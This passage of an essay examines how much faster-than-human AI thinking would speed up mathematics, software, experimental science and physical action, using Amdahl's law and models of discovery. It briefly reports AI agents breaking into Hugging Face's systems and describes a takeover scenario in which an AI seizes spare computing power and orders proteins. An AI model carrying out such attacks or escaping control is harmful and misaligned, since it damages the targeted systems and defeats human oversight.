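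Hutter expects the benefit of more speed to depend on the kind of problem. Many AI methods give better answers the longer they run. With unlimited computing power, some of them can find the best possible answer to simple, well-defined search and planning problems. On more realistic problems, especially those that involve learning, they usually stop improving before they reach it. Walsh points out that if each improvement a system makes to itself is half the size of the one before, the system can improve forever without becoming more than twice as intelligent as when it started.

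### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check many of its results, so the full value of fast thinking ought to be visible there. The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problem set in between. But the rise is far too large for speed to explain, since the standard output speed of leading models has only about doubled since 2024. Most of it must come from better reasoning, some of which may also be longer. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, which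 a difference in speed alone would not explain.

Open research problems are a harder test than a benchmark. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, mostly the work of an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. The collection includes claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed solution to the free group factor problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the latter has been open since the 1940s.

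Three hours of thinking at 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, equals 300 hours of human thought, or less than two months of full-time work. Specialists have presumably spent far more than that on a famous problem that has been open for some eighty years. If the model solved such problems in anything like its average time, and the proofs are right, it needed less thinking time than human mathematicians had already spent in vain, so speed does not explain its success. It may have known more fields or made a better choice of what to try.

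Speed could explain most of a machine's success on obscure problems. If no one has ever spent a month on a question, a competent thinker who can do a month's work in an afternoon has a good chance of being the first to answer it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted whether anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions its model had worked on, which were very specialised or ran against what experts believed, and suspected that the model had posed these itself.

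The release also shows that one fast copy adds little when problems are independent, because many slower copies can work on them at the same time. Even if each of the 722 manuscripts counts as a separate result, they took about 2,200 hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking in total, which ninety copies could finish in a day. OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. But in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology advises treating this claim as unverified until others can use the model and repeat the results.

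Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. These failures would probably be better evidence about the value of speed than the successes are. If the model spent similar amounts of time on the solved and unsolved problems, something other than speed determined which ones it could solve.

OpenAI used far more computing power on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September OpenAI claimed a solution. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that this took about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and checking. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased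 frontier AI model* describes a large swarm of agents and a reported computing cost of millions of dollars. OpenAI combined speed with many agents, so the elapsed time alone doesn't measure how much thinking they did.

It is not yet clear whether all the new results are correct. Infobae reports that about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release come with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs that no computer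 has checked.

Human review of a major result can take months or years. If a model writes a proof in three hours and experts need six months to check it, writing the proof instantly would shorten the whole process by less than 0.1 per cent. Poor writing lengthens the delay. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

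Lean removes much of this delay, because a computer can check a formal proof at computer speed. But someone still has to confirm that the formal proof matches the claim in the paper. According to Hindustan Times, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. OpenAI also has an unpublished 1,147-page proof for another prize problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before OpenAI publishes it.

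### Porting a program

Software can be even quicker to check than mathematics. In 2026, an AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. A port adapts an existing program to a new language or system. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 5.4 million tokens. A person typing 40 words a minute would need more than nine months of full-time work just to enter that much text. GPT-6 Astra, at the slower of its two measured speeds, could produce it in a little over a day.

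Eleven days is fast by human standards, but about ten times longer than one copy of a current model would need to write out the code once. The rest of the time presumably went on planning, testing and correcting mistakes, and several copies working at once could have shared the writing. Faster text generation would have shortened only part of the eleven days. A port is also an unusually favourable case, because the old program already defines what the new one has to do, and a programmer can run the same tests on both and compare the results within minutes.

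## Why a fast thinker still waits for experiments

### Thinkism

A computer can check a program or a formal proof in minutes, but testing a claim about how cells age requires watching cells age. Kelly based his objection on this difference in *Thinkism*, a late 2008 post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his word for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem through thought alone.

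Kelly was criticizing a scenario that he attributes to believers in the Singularity. In it, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, learns to design artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails rush orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later it receives the proteins by courier, and they assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology. Kelly said that "not much" would really happen on the day after such an AI appeared.

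He thinks machines smarter than people are probably possible, perhaps well before 2045, and he doesn't doubt that they would speed up science. But he gives two reasons why they would not speed it up without limit, which he tends not to separate. First, thinking cannot supply facts nobody has observed. He says physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Second, collecting facts takes time, even when everyone knows which ones are missing. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, so experiments on living things take days, months or years.

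Drug development shows how long such waits can be. Luuk (2026), a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, writes in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that making a new compound takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, clinical trials take years and long-term observation takes decades. Luuk also cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 but did not detect until 2012. A faster thinker might have predicted the particle and designed the collider earlier, but would still have needed the collider to detect it.

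The protein scenario includes some waiting, since the two days before the courier arrives would last about 55 subjective years at 10,000 times human speed. But in the scenario, the proteins work on the first attempt. If the first 49 designs failed and each attempt took two days, the machine would have its device after 100 days. That is still very fast by human standards, so the strength of Kelly's objection depends on how many rounds of testing a problem needs and how long each round takes.

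### Six years of thought and four of waiting

Amdahl's law turns the objection into arithmetic. Let p be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and let s be the speed ratio. If nothing else changes, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes people ten years, six spent thinking and four waiting for experiments, so that p, the fraction of time spent thinking, is 0.6. A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster would cut the six years of thinking to about five hours, but it would still wait four years for the experiments. It would finish in just over four years, about 2.5 times as fast as people.

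| Speed ratio | Thinking | Whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 years | 10 years | 1 |
| 10 | 7 months | 4 years 7 months | 2.2 |
| 100 | 22 days | 4 years 22 days | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 5 hours | 4 years 5 hours | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 4 years 3 minutes | 2.5 |

Thinking ten times faster than humans captures most of the time savings, and going from ten to a million saves only another seven months. For a project like this one, it hardly matters whether machines reach Yudkowsky and Soares's figure of 10,000 or stay within Amodei's range of 10 to 100.

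The limit depends heavily on p. If people spent 90 per cent of the time thinking, the project could go at most ten times faster, and at 99 per cent, at most a hundred times. For a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster to speed up the whole project 5,000 times, waiting could take up only about nine hours of the original ten years. Nobody has measured p for science as a whole, but p is presumably close to 1 for a pure mathematician and very small for someone who follows the same patients for twenty years.

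The formula also treats the four years of waiting as fixed. A machine with a speed ratio of 10,000 would have 40,000 years of its own time during that wait to look for ways to shorten it. Most replies to Kelly start with this point.

### Shortening the wait

*Think Twice* (2013), a direct reply to Kelly, lists four ways to get results sooner: run each experiment faster, learn more from it, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones.

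Making an experiment smaller can make it faster. In the reply's example, a machine could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond in a microscopic vacuum chamber instead of dropping weights from the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The time an object takes to fall is proportional to the square root of the distance, so a fall of one millimetre takes about 14 thousandths of a second, about 240 times faster than the 3.4-second fall from the top of the tower. But using fewer cells doesn't speed up cell division, since ten cells take about as long to divide as a million do.

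*Think Twice* proposes chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at a higher speed. This is a kind of proxy, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow one. Reliable biological markers of ageing would be another proxy. Amodei guesses that they may be what researchers need most to extend human life, because the markers would let them test a treatment without waiting decades to see who died.

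But someone has to show that the proxy works. Researchers could test a marker of ageing with very little new waiting by using blood samples stored long ago from people whose lifespans they now know. A harder problem is that a drug might improve the marker without slowing ageing. The old samples can't rule this out because they come from people who never took the drug.

Running experiments side by side is already routine. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each, and hypothetical warehouses of such machines running hundreds of millions of experiments together. Even these warehouses could not test everything. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ potentially interesting drug-like molecules. At a billion tests a day, testing them all would take 10²⁴ days, far longer than the age of the universe. A larger warehouse also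 doesn't help when researchers need the result of one experiment to design the next.

Choosing experiments better can save far more time than either method. Suppose there are 1,000 possible explanations, exactly one is right, and each test takes a month. A researcher who checks them one by one could need 999 tests, or about 83 years. If each test can rule out half of the remaining explanations, the researcher needs at most ten tests, or ten months. The researcher could do even better by numbering the explanations in binary and designing ten tests that each reveal one digit of the right explanation's number. These tests can all run at the same time, so the researcher would have the answer in one month.

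In this example, careful thought cuts 83 years to a month, a much larger saving than Amdahl's law would suggest if the 83 years were fixed. It does not cut the time further because one test takes a month. The example also assumes that there are tests that divide the explanations this neatly and that someone can build them. In practice the choice is often cruder. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) describes scientists who want to run 100 experiments, have money for ten, and ask a model which hypotheses to test first.

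*Think Twice* also offers historical evidence that experiments are not always what holds discovery back. Ancient civilisations apparently had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first well-documented flight took place in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. But radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers arrived within the six years of the Second World War. *Think Twice* estimates that the pace of innovation in those years was three or four times the pre-war rate.

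The wartime figure is a guess, as *Think Twice* more or less admits, and engineers had started work on radar and jet engines before the war. The balloon is better evidence, since it seems to have needed only an idea and cloth. Still, a search for inventions that could have come earlier will find cases where the necessary knowledge already existed and miss those where it didn't.

### How much existing data could reveal

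A machine might avoid some experiments if existing data contained more than people have noticed. Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* makes a case for this. The story is set in a world where the average person is about as clever as our brightest. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern, one bit per second, and after nearly seven weeks people have received just over four million bits. They work out that the bits form something like a picture, and after years of study they have a theory that it shows objects in five-dimensional space. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and then a third.

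Humanity eventually understands the physics of the senders' universe, realises it is living in a simulation, and escapes. This takes half a billion years for humanity but only about three days for the senders. In the story, humanity stands for the fast AI, and the slow, rather dim senders stand for us.

Yudkowsky concluded that even Einstein fell far short of using his evidence efficiently. He claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it would not necessarily prefer it to Newton's theory. He accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data, because each new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities. But twenty bits could in principle pick out one theory from a million equally likely ones, and a single photograph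 contains millions of bits.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, by a computational physicist who blogs as titotal, considers what falling apples would reveal about gravity. In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side show no visible sign of this. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of about three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. In ten seconds, the attraction would move each apple by about a billionth of a metre. titotal gives a distance about ten times smaller, but a webcam could not detect either.

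To measure this force in the eighteenth century, Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very delicate balance and a cage to keep out draughts. Evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's was even harder to get. It came from a drift in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and from starlight bending slightly near the Sun during an eclipse. Such measurements have to be made deliberately. Extra frames of the apple don't help much, because they repeat what the earlier ones showed.

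titotal adds a neat trick. The pictures of an apple and of grass that illustrate the article are computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's. A machine that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky said only that the machine would consider general relativity, while titotal, who acknowledges reading a stronger claim into the passage, shows that the machine would have no good reason to believe it. Yudkowsky's own story supports this. Despite years of work on the first picture, humanity's best minds could not choose between two rival theories until the second picture arrived ten years later and gave them more data.

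A real AI would not have to infer physics from an apple, since it could read the whole scientific literature. titotal agrees that an AI with the same information as human scientists could have found the laws of physics far faster than they did. But nobody knows how many undiscovered results existing data would support. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is encouraging because it can replace months of laboratory work on a single protein. However, it learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had spent about fifty years measuring.

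In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose a test of whether existing data is enough for a major discovery. A committee would choose a past breakthrough and give an AI system all the knowledge available before it and nothing later. If the system made the breakthrough, the old data must have been enough. The researchers admit that removing every trace of later knowledge would be difficult. ARIA, a British agency that funds research, says in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) that it is still debated whether current models can infer genuinely new laws or only simple variations on what they have seen.

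### Simulation

If a machine could simulate a cell accurately, it could experiment on the simulation at its own speed. *Think Twice* predicts that advanced computers will simulate more and more of the physical world in this way, much as engineers now design large bridges by calculation. Kelly replies that someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which still live at their usual pace.

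A simulation can also be slower than the thing it simulates. Programs that follow individual atoms usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, because the bonds between atoms vibrate so quickly. Simulating one second therefore takes about 10¹⁵ steps, and each depends on the one before. A computer that completed a billion steps per second, much faster than any present machine, would need more than eleven days to simulate that second. At that rate, simulating a cell that takes a day to divide would take about 2,700 years per division.

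Adding more computers would not help much, because the steps have to happen in order. To run faster than real life, a simulation has to leave out detail, for instance by treating a whole protein as one object and describing its behavior with a few numbers, which someone has to find. titotal illustrates this with a picture of grass. A machine could guess from the picture that something holds the blades up, but it could not learn their density, their mass or what goes on inside their cells.

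Bridges are easy to simulate because engineers measured the strength of steel long ago and know which forces matter. Biologists lack many of the corresponding measurements for living cells. Simulation can therefore save a lot of time in fields that experimenters have explored thoroughly, but much less in new ones.

### Luuk's model of discovery

Luuk tries to put a number on how much good choice of experiments can help. In his model, a researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction r of them are productive, meaning that testing them leads to progress. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β the researcher picks the best hypothesis available, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance of picking a productive hypothesis is then

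π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

Every test takes the same time, however intelligent the researcher is. A more intelligent researcher therefore reaches the next success sooner by a factor of

M = π(β_high) ÷ π(β_low)

If one hypothesis in 100 is productive, a researcher with β = 0.9 picks a productive one about 90 per cent of the time and a researcher with β = 0.1 about 11 per cent of the time, so M, the ratio of the two, is about 8.3. If half the hypotheses are productive, the chances are 95 and 55 per cent, and M falls to 1.7. Intelligence therefore helps most when good hypotheses are rare, but M cannot exceed β_high/β_low, which here is 9.

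Luuk then ran simulations with 100 linked hypotheses, some of which a researcher could test only after confirming others. Most of his six scenarios also included useless hypotheses, up to nine for each real one. The researcher with β = 0.9 finished 1.8 to 8.9 times faster than the one with β = 0.1. Even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the scenario for physical research, where an ordinary test takes 100 units, compared with 9.4 in the matching digital scenario, where a test takes one unit.

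These results follow largely from the assumptions. Dividing each total by the length of a test shows that the perfect researcher ran about nine tests in both cases, so nearly all of the difference between 902 and 9.4 comes from the hundredfold difference in test time that Luuk assumed.

The limit on M is also built into the model. Since β is a probability, it can't exceed 1, so nobody can outperform a researcher whose β is 0.1 by more than ten times. If an ordinary researcher's β were 0.0009, a machine with a β of 0.9 could do at most 1,000 times better, and in Luuk's simulations the gain over such a researcher reached 82 times. We can't use the model to tell how far human scientists could be surpassed, because nobody knows their β.

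Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's strongest assumption. He argues that a better experimental method is itself a hypothesis, which someone has to test at the old speed. That is true of the new method's own test, but later tests that use the method need not run at the old speed. Suppose a researcher runs nine tests, the first takes 100 units of time, and what they learn from each one halves the length of the next. The total falls from 900 units to about 200, and the first test accounts for about half of that.

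The number of tests could fall too. In the model, even a perfect researcher runs a separate test for each hypothesis they confirm, one at a time. An experiment that settled three hypotheses at once would reduce the total time, as would testing unrelated hypotheses in parallel. Luuk replies that parallel tests often can't shorten the wait for a crucial result, which is right when each test depends on the last. He also thinks that more informative experiments would make little difference, but that seems too quick, because it holds only if one experiment can't settle several hypotheses.

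Thinking takes no time in this model, so making a researcher think 10,000 times faster changes nothing unless the extra thought raises β. The model therefore covers the part of a project that Amdahl's law treated as fixed, and the two can be combined. If a machine cuts the six years of thought in the earlier ten-year project to five hours, and finishes the experiments 8.9 times faster by choosing them better, the four years of waiting become about five and a half months and the whole project goes about 22 times faster. If the machine chose experiments perfectly, and the human β were 0.1, the project would go about 25 times faster.

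Protein design offers a rough real-world measurement of M, since M is one success rate divided by another. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports an Anthropic study in which Claude designed binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) and outside companies tested them in a laboratory. Between 22.6 and 35.1 per cent of the designs worked, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in a typical design campaign. This gives an M of between 1.5 and 3.5. Even if every design had worked, M would have been only about 7 to 10.

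A higher success rate may not save any time here. If the laboratory tests all the designs in one batch, the results arrive on the same day whether 10 per cent of them work or 35 per cent. The higher rate then mostly saves money, unless at the lower rate the first batch would have contained no successes and the designers would have had to order another.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei argues that building hardware and running biological experiments take time, so even a very capable AI would not transform the world in seconds or days. He also rejects the idea that such an AI would add very little. He suggests asking how much a given task gains from extra intelligence, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, a phrase drawn from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and similarly a laboratory with plenty of ideas may gain little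 from another one.

He names five things that limit what intelligence can do. Kelly raised two of them, the speed of the outside world and the need for data. Particle physicists, for example, already have more theories than their accelerators can test. A third limit is that some systems are inherently unpredictable. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only ten days. The other two are the laws of physics, which set absolute limits, and constraints from humans, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials.

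Amodei thinks many of these limits would weaken with time. An AI might at first have to wait for animal experiments, but it could use the wait to develop a method that gives the same information from cells in a dish. Kelly's argument is therefore more convincing about the first days or months after a very fast thinker appears than about the following ten years.

Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. He thinks more talent could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. His best example is CRISPR. Biologists had known about it in bacteria since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He also notes that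 the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments.

The CRISPR example is persuasive but benefits from hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew about many curious features of bacteria, and a clever machine would have had to test a good number to find out which were useful. Amodei himself calls his figures guesses.

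He is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. A thousand years in ten is the same average rate as 100 years in one, so his objection must be that a single year leaves too little time for slow experiments to finish and for researchers to learn from them and try again. Ten years allows several rounds of experiments, and an AI could run an enormous number of projects in parallel during each round.

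A better thinker could shorten some clinical trials by designing better drugs, even if patients' bodies responded no faster. Amodei points out that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. But a trial that must show a drug is safe over ten years would still take ten years.

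By Amdahl's law, completing the ten-year project ten times faster would require cutting the four years of experiments to less than one. The combined estimate of 22 times is rough, but it would allow that. Amodei's figure for biology therefore seems possible if a machine is much better than people at choosing experiments, but faster thinking alone would not be enough.

### Research in 2026

In an autonomous laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next. This removes the gaps between experiments, but each chemical reaction still takes just as long. If a reaction takes eight hours, people who start one each working day complete five a week, while a robot that works around the clock completes 21, just over four times as many. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes the potential for "massive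 acceleration" when such laboratories work with AI systems that propose hypotheses, but reported in June that only the "early shoots" had appeared.

Some of the delay in ordinary laboratories has little to do with thinking or experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a test in which Claude analysed measurements of a chemical sample and produced a report in under 25 minutes. A chemist would need 30 minutes to an hour, so Claude was at most about two and a half times faster. But the laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, about 230 times as long as Claude took. Presumably the sample or the chemist spent much of that time waiting for other work. The figures are Anthropic's own, and the comparison slightly favours Claude because the laboratory also ran a confirmatory test that Claude only proposed.

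The pattern of recent discoveries is roughly what Kelly would expect. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most recent discoveries made with AI have been in fields where people can check the results fairly quickly, such as mathematics, and that AI is only beginning to speed up the life sciences, where checking is slower and more expensive. Slow experiments may not be the whole explanation. The models may also be better at mathematics than at biology, because companies can train them more easily on problems with answers they can check.

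Research on AI itself ought to be a favourable case for a fast thinker, because most of its experiments run on computers, but training a large model can still take months. If AI systems instantly did the tasks that had filled a quarter of a project's time, the whole project would go only a third faster. To double the pace, they would have to eliminate half of the total time. If training runs took up more than half of it, the systems would also have to find ways to shorten the runs.

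## From plans to action through people, computers and machines

A machine with a plan still has to carry it out, and at first it can use only the means that already exist. It can drive motors and robots, send instructions to other computers, or get people to act. Luuk calls the set of actions open to a system its control. Control depends on the system's permissions, tools, physical access and institutional approval, and thinking faster does not by itself increase any of these.

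The available channels run at very different speeds. For a mind with a speed ratio of 10,000, some ordinary delays would feel like this:

| Event | Clock time | Subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| Request to a computer in the same building, and its reply | 0.5 milliseconds | 5 seconds |
| Wait for the next frame from a 60-frame-a-second camera | 17 milliseconds | nearly 3 minutes |
| Signal at the speed of light to the far side of the Earth and back | 0.13 seconds | 22 minutes |
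| Movement of an arm | 0.5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| Spoken sentence | 5 seconds | 14 hours |
| Reply to an email | 1 hour | 14 months |
| Next-day delivery | 1 day | 27 years |
| Permit | 1 month | about 820 years |

The 22-minute wait is for a signal travelling 40,000 kilometres through empty space. Light is about a third slower in an optical fibre, so the wait would be at least 33 minutes over a real cable.

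None of this makes the machine slower than a person by the clock. A robot arm takes the same half-second to reach for a tool whoever controls it, but a fast mind can cut out the pauses between movements. Suppose a mechanic spends an hour on a repair, 20 minutes of it moving and 40 minutes thinking. A machine with equally quick arms could finish in little more than 20 minutes, or in about ten if it found a repair that needed half as many movements. It could also correct each movement partway through, because its camera would supply 30 frames in that half-second and it would have the equivalent of nearly three minutes of human thought for each one. Such corrections would help a lot with a task like catching a falling teacup, though they would add very little when tightening a bolt.

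At the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects, the subjective waits are much shorter. An arm movement takes 5 to 50 subjective seconds, and an hour's wait for a reply becomes ten hours to four days.

### Smaller bodies for faster minds

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy run by brain emulations, many of which think much faster than humans. He argues that faster minds suit smaller bodies, because smaller limbs can move back and forth more quickly.

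The argument rests on how force and mass change with size. Shrink an arm by a factor of k in every dimension and keep the materials the same. The force of a muscle depends on its cross-section, so it falls by k². The arm's mass falls by k³, so its acceleration rises by k. Starting from rest, the time the arm needs to cover a distance d at acceleration a is

t = √(2d ÷ a)

Since d falls by a factor of k and a rises by a factor of k, the time also falls by a factor of k. A body 1.7 millimetres tall would suit a mind that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human. For a mind 10,000 times faster, the body would be 0.17 millimetres tall, roughly the width of two human hairs. Its arm would complete the half-second movement in 50 millionths of a second, which would feel like half a second to its mind.

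Signals also take less time to travel through a smaller body. *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, a commentary on measurements of animal nerves, compares an elephant's limb with a shrew's. The elephant's limb is 100 times as long, but its nerve signals travel less than twice as fast, so they take about 50 times as long to arrive.

The mind would not fit into such a body, because even a machine as efficient as the brain would need far too much power to think at that speed. The mind would have to control the body from outside. For it to experience a delay of less than a tenth of a second, a signal would have to go there and back in 10 millionths of a second, so the mind could be no more than 1.5 kilometres away.

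Small bodies also don't travel any faster. In the calculation above, acceleration rises by a factor of k but lasts only 1/k as long, so the arm's top speed stays the same. A tiny machine moving at two metres per second would still need five seconds to cross a ten-metre room, or about 14 subjective hours. Small animals are even slower than the calculation suggests, because top speed is roughly proportional to body length from bacteria to large vertebrates. A small animal therefore takes about as long as a large one to travel its own length. Wings fit Hanson's argument better, since a mosquito beats its wings several hundred times a second and a swan only three or four times.

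Tiny bodies would also be weak. A person who can lift 50 kilograms, shrunk to a ten-thousandth of their height, could lift half a milligram. A hundred million of these bodies, weighing only about seven grams in total, could lift the 50 kilograms together, but someone would have to make them, and they would have to grip the load and pull at the same moment. Hanson's argument is about which bodies a fast mind would want in an economy that could build them, and gives no reason to expect the cranes, lorries and ships that exist now to move faster.

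### Computers as the fast channel

A fast mind waits least when it acts through other computers. It can use them to write to people, move money, place orders and operate any networked equipment, usually within a fraction of a second.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into some of the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) described the breach as apparently one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. METR later found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had taken part over six days and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI agents reconstructed the attacking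 agents' tens of thousands of actions in hours, work that would usually take days.

Defenders can therefore use the fast channel too, so an attacker's advantage depends on how much faster it is than their machines, and that gap may be far smaller than the one between it and people. But Luuk, who expects physical experiments to slow a superintelligence down, treats purely digital fields as the main exception, since a system there can test ideas quickly and may also gain new permissions quickly. He recommends designs that "put physics in the loop". A simple example would be a switch that someone has to turn by hand.

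What a computer can do in the world depends on what is connected to it. A program that controls the switches can cut the power to a city in seconds, but it can't produce a new power station that quickly, because the steel still has to arrive by lorry. Even ordering the steel may be slow if the seller's bank holds the payment until the next morning. Digital control is therefore much better suited to stopping or redirecting existing equipment than to building anything new.

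### People and institutions as the slow channel

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" is probably the best-known argument that people and institutions set the pace of change. They separate the invention of a method from its development into products, its adoption by users, and its diffusion, in which organisations change how they work to take advantage of it. The later stages may be slow even when invention is rapid.

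Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. Somebody could have drawn the better floor plan in an afternoon, but the owners had to learn that they needed it, then rebuild the factory and retrain the workers.

The two count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, most slowly where mistakes can kill people. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people can restrict that power however capable the system becomes.

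Critics point out that chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can have access to a product, and even try it, without changing how they work. However, in a joint article with the AI 2027 forecasters, they agreed that a sufficiently strong general AI would not be a normal technology if deployed in the near future. This concession is important because the claim about fast thinkers assumes such a machine, whereas the essay's evidence is about technologies that depended on people to put them to use.

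Another objection is that greater intelligence would not immediately improve our equipment. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, Vinding imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would go no faster and their power stations would produce no more energy. They might improve this equipment sooner than we would, but Vinding argues that most of it already runs at 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency that physics allows. Perfect machines would therefore get at most 2.5 to 6.7 times as much out of the same energy. People could also build more machines, but only with the machines and energy they already had.

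Vinding is right about the first morning, but efficiency isn't the only way to get more from existing equipment. A typical private car is parked more than 90% of the time, so if people were much better at sharing cars, the same cars could carry far more passengers without better engines. Vinding also points out that computing power has grown exponentially for decades while economic growth has slowed slightly. This is decent evidence that more computing power alone doesn't speed up an economy. It is weaker evidence about machines that can do all the thinking, because people still did most of the thinking during those decades.

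Luuk's simulations show why required approvals matter most for the most capable systems. In some versions of his model, a researcher has to wait for approval at ten of the 100 hypotheses. In the digital scenario without these waits, the researcher who usually chose the best hypothesis finished 8.6 times faster than one who seldom did. With them, the lead fell to 2.8 times, because the waits added the same time for both. For example, if one researcher needs 86 days and another needs ten, 32 days of waiting raises their totals to 118 and 42. Luuk assumes, though, that a more capable researcher can't get approvals sooner or avoid needing them.

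### How much faster code becomes finished software

Programming offers a rare chance to measure how much of a gain in speed carries through to the finished product, because each stage leaves a record. Programmers save their changes in small batches called commits, submit larger bundles called pull requests for colleagues to review, and eventually publish a release that people can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They studied three generations of AI tools: programs that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task away and finish it alone. Developers who adopted all three increased their output by very different amounts at different stages:

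| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times (up 180 per cent) |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times (up 30 per cent) |

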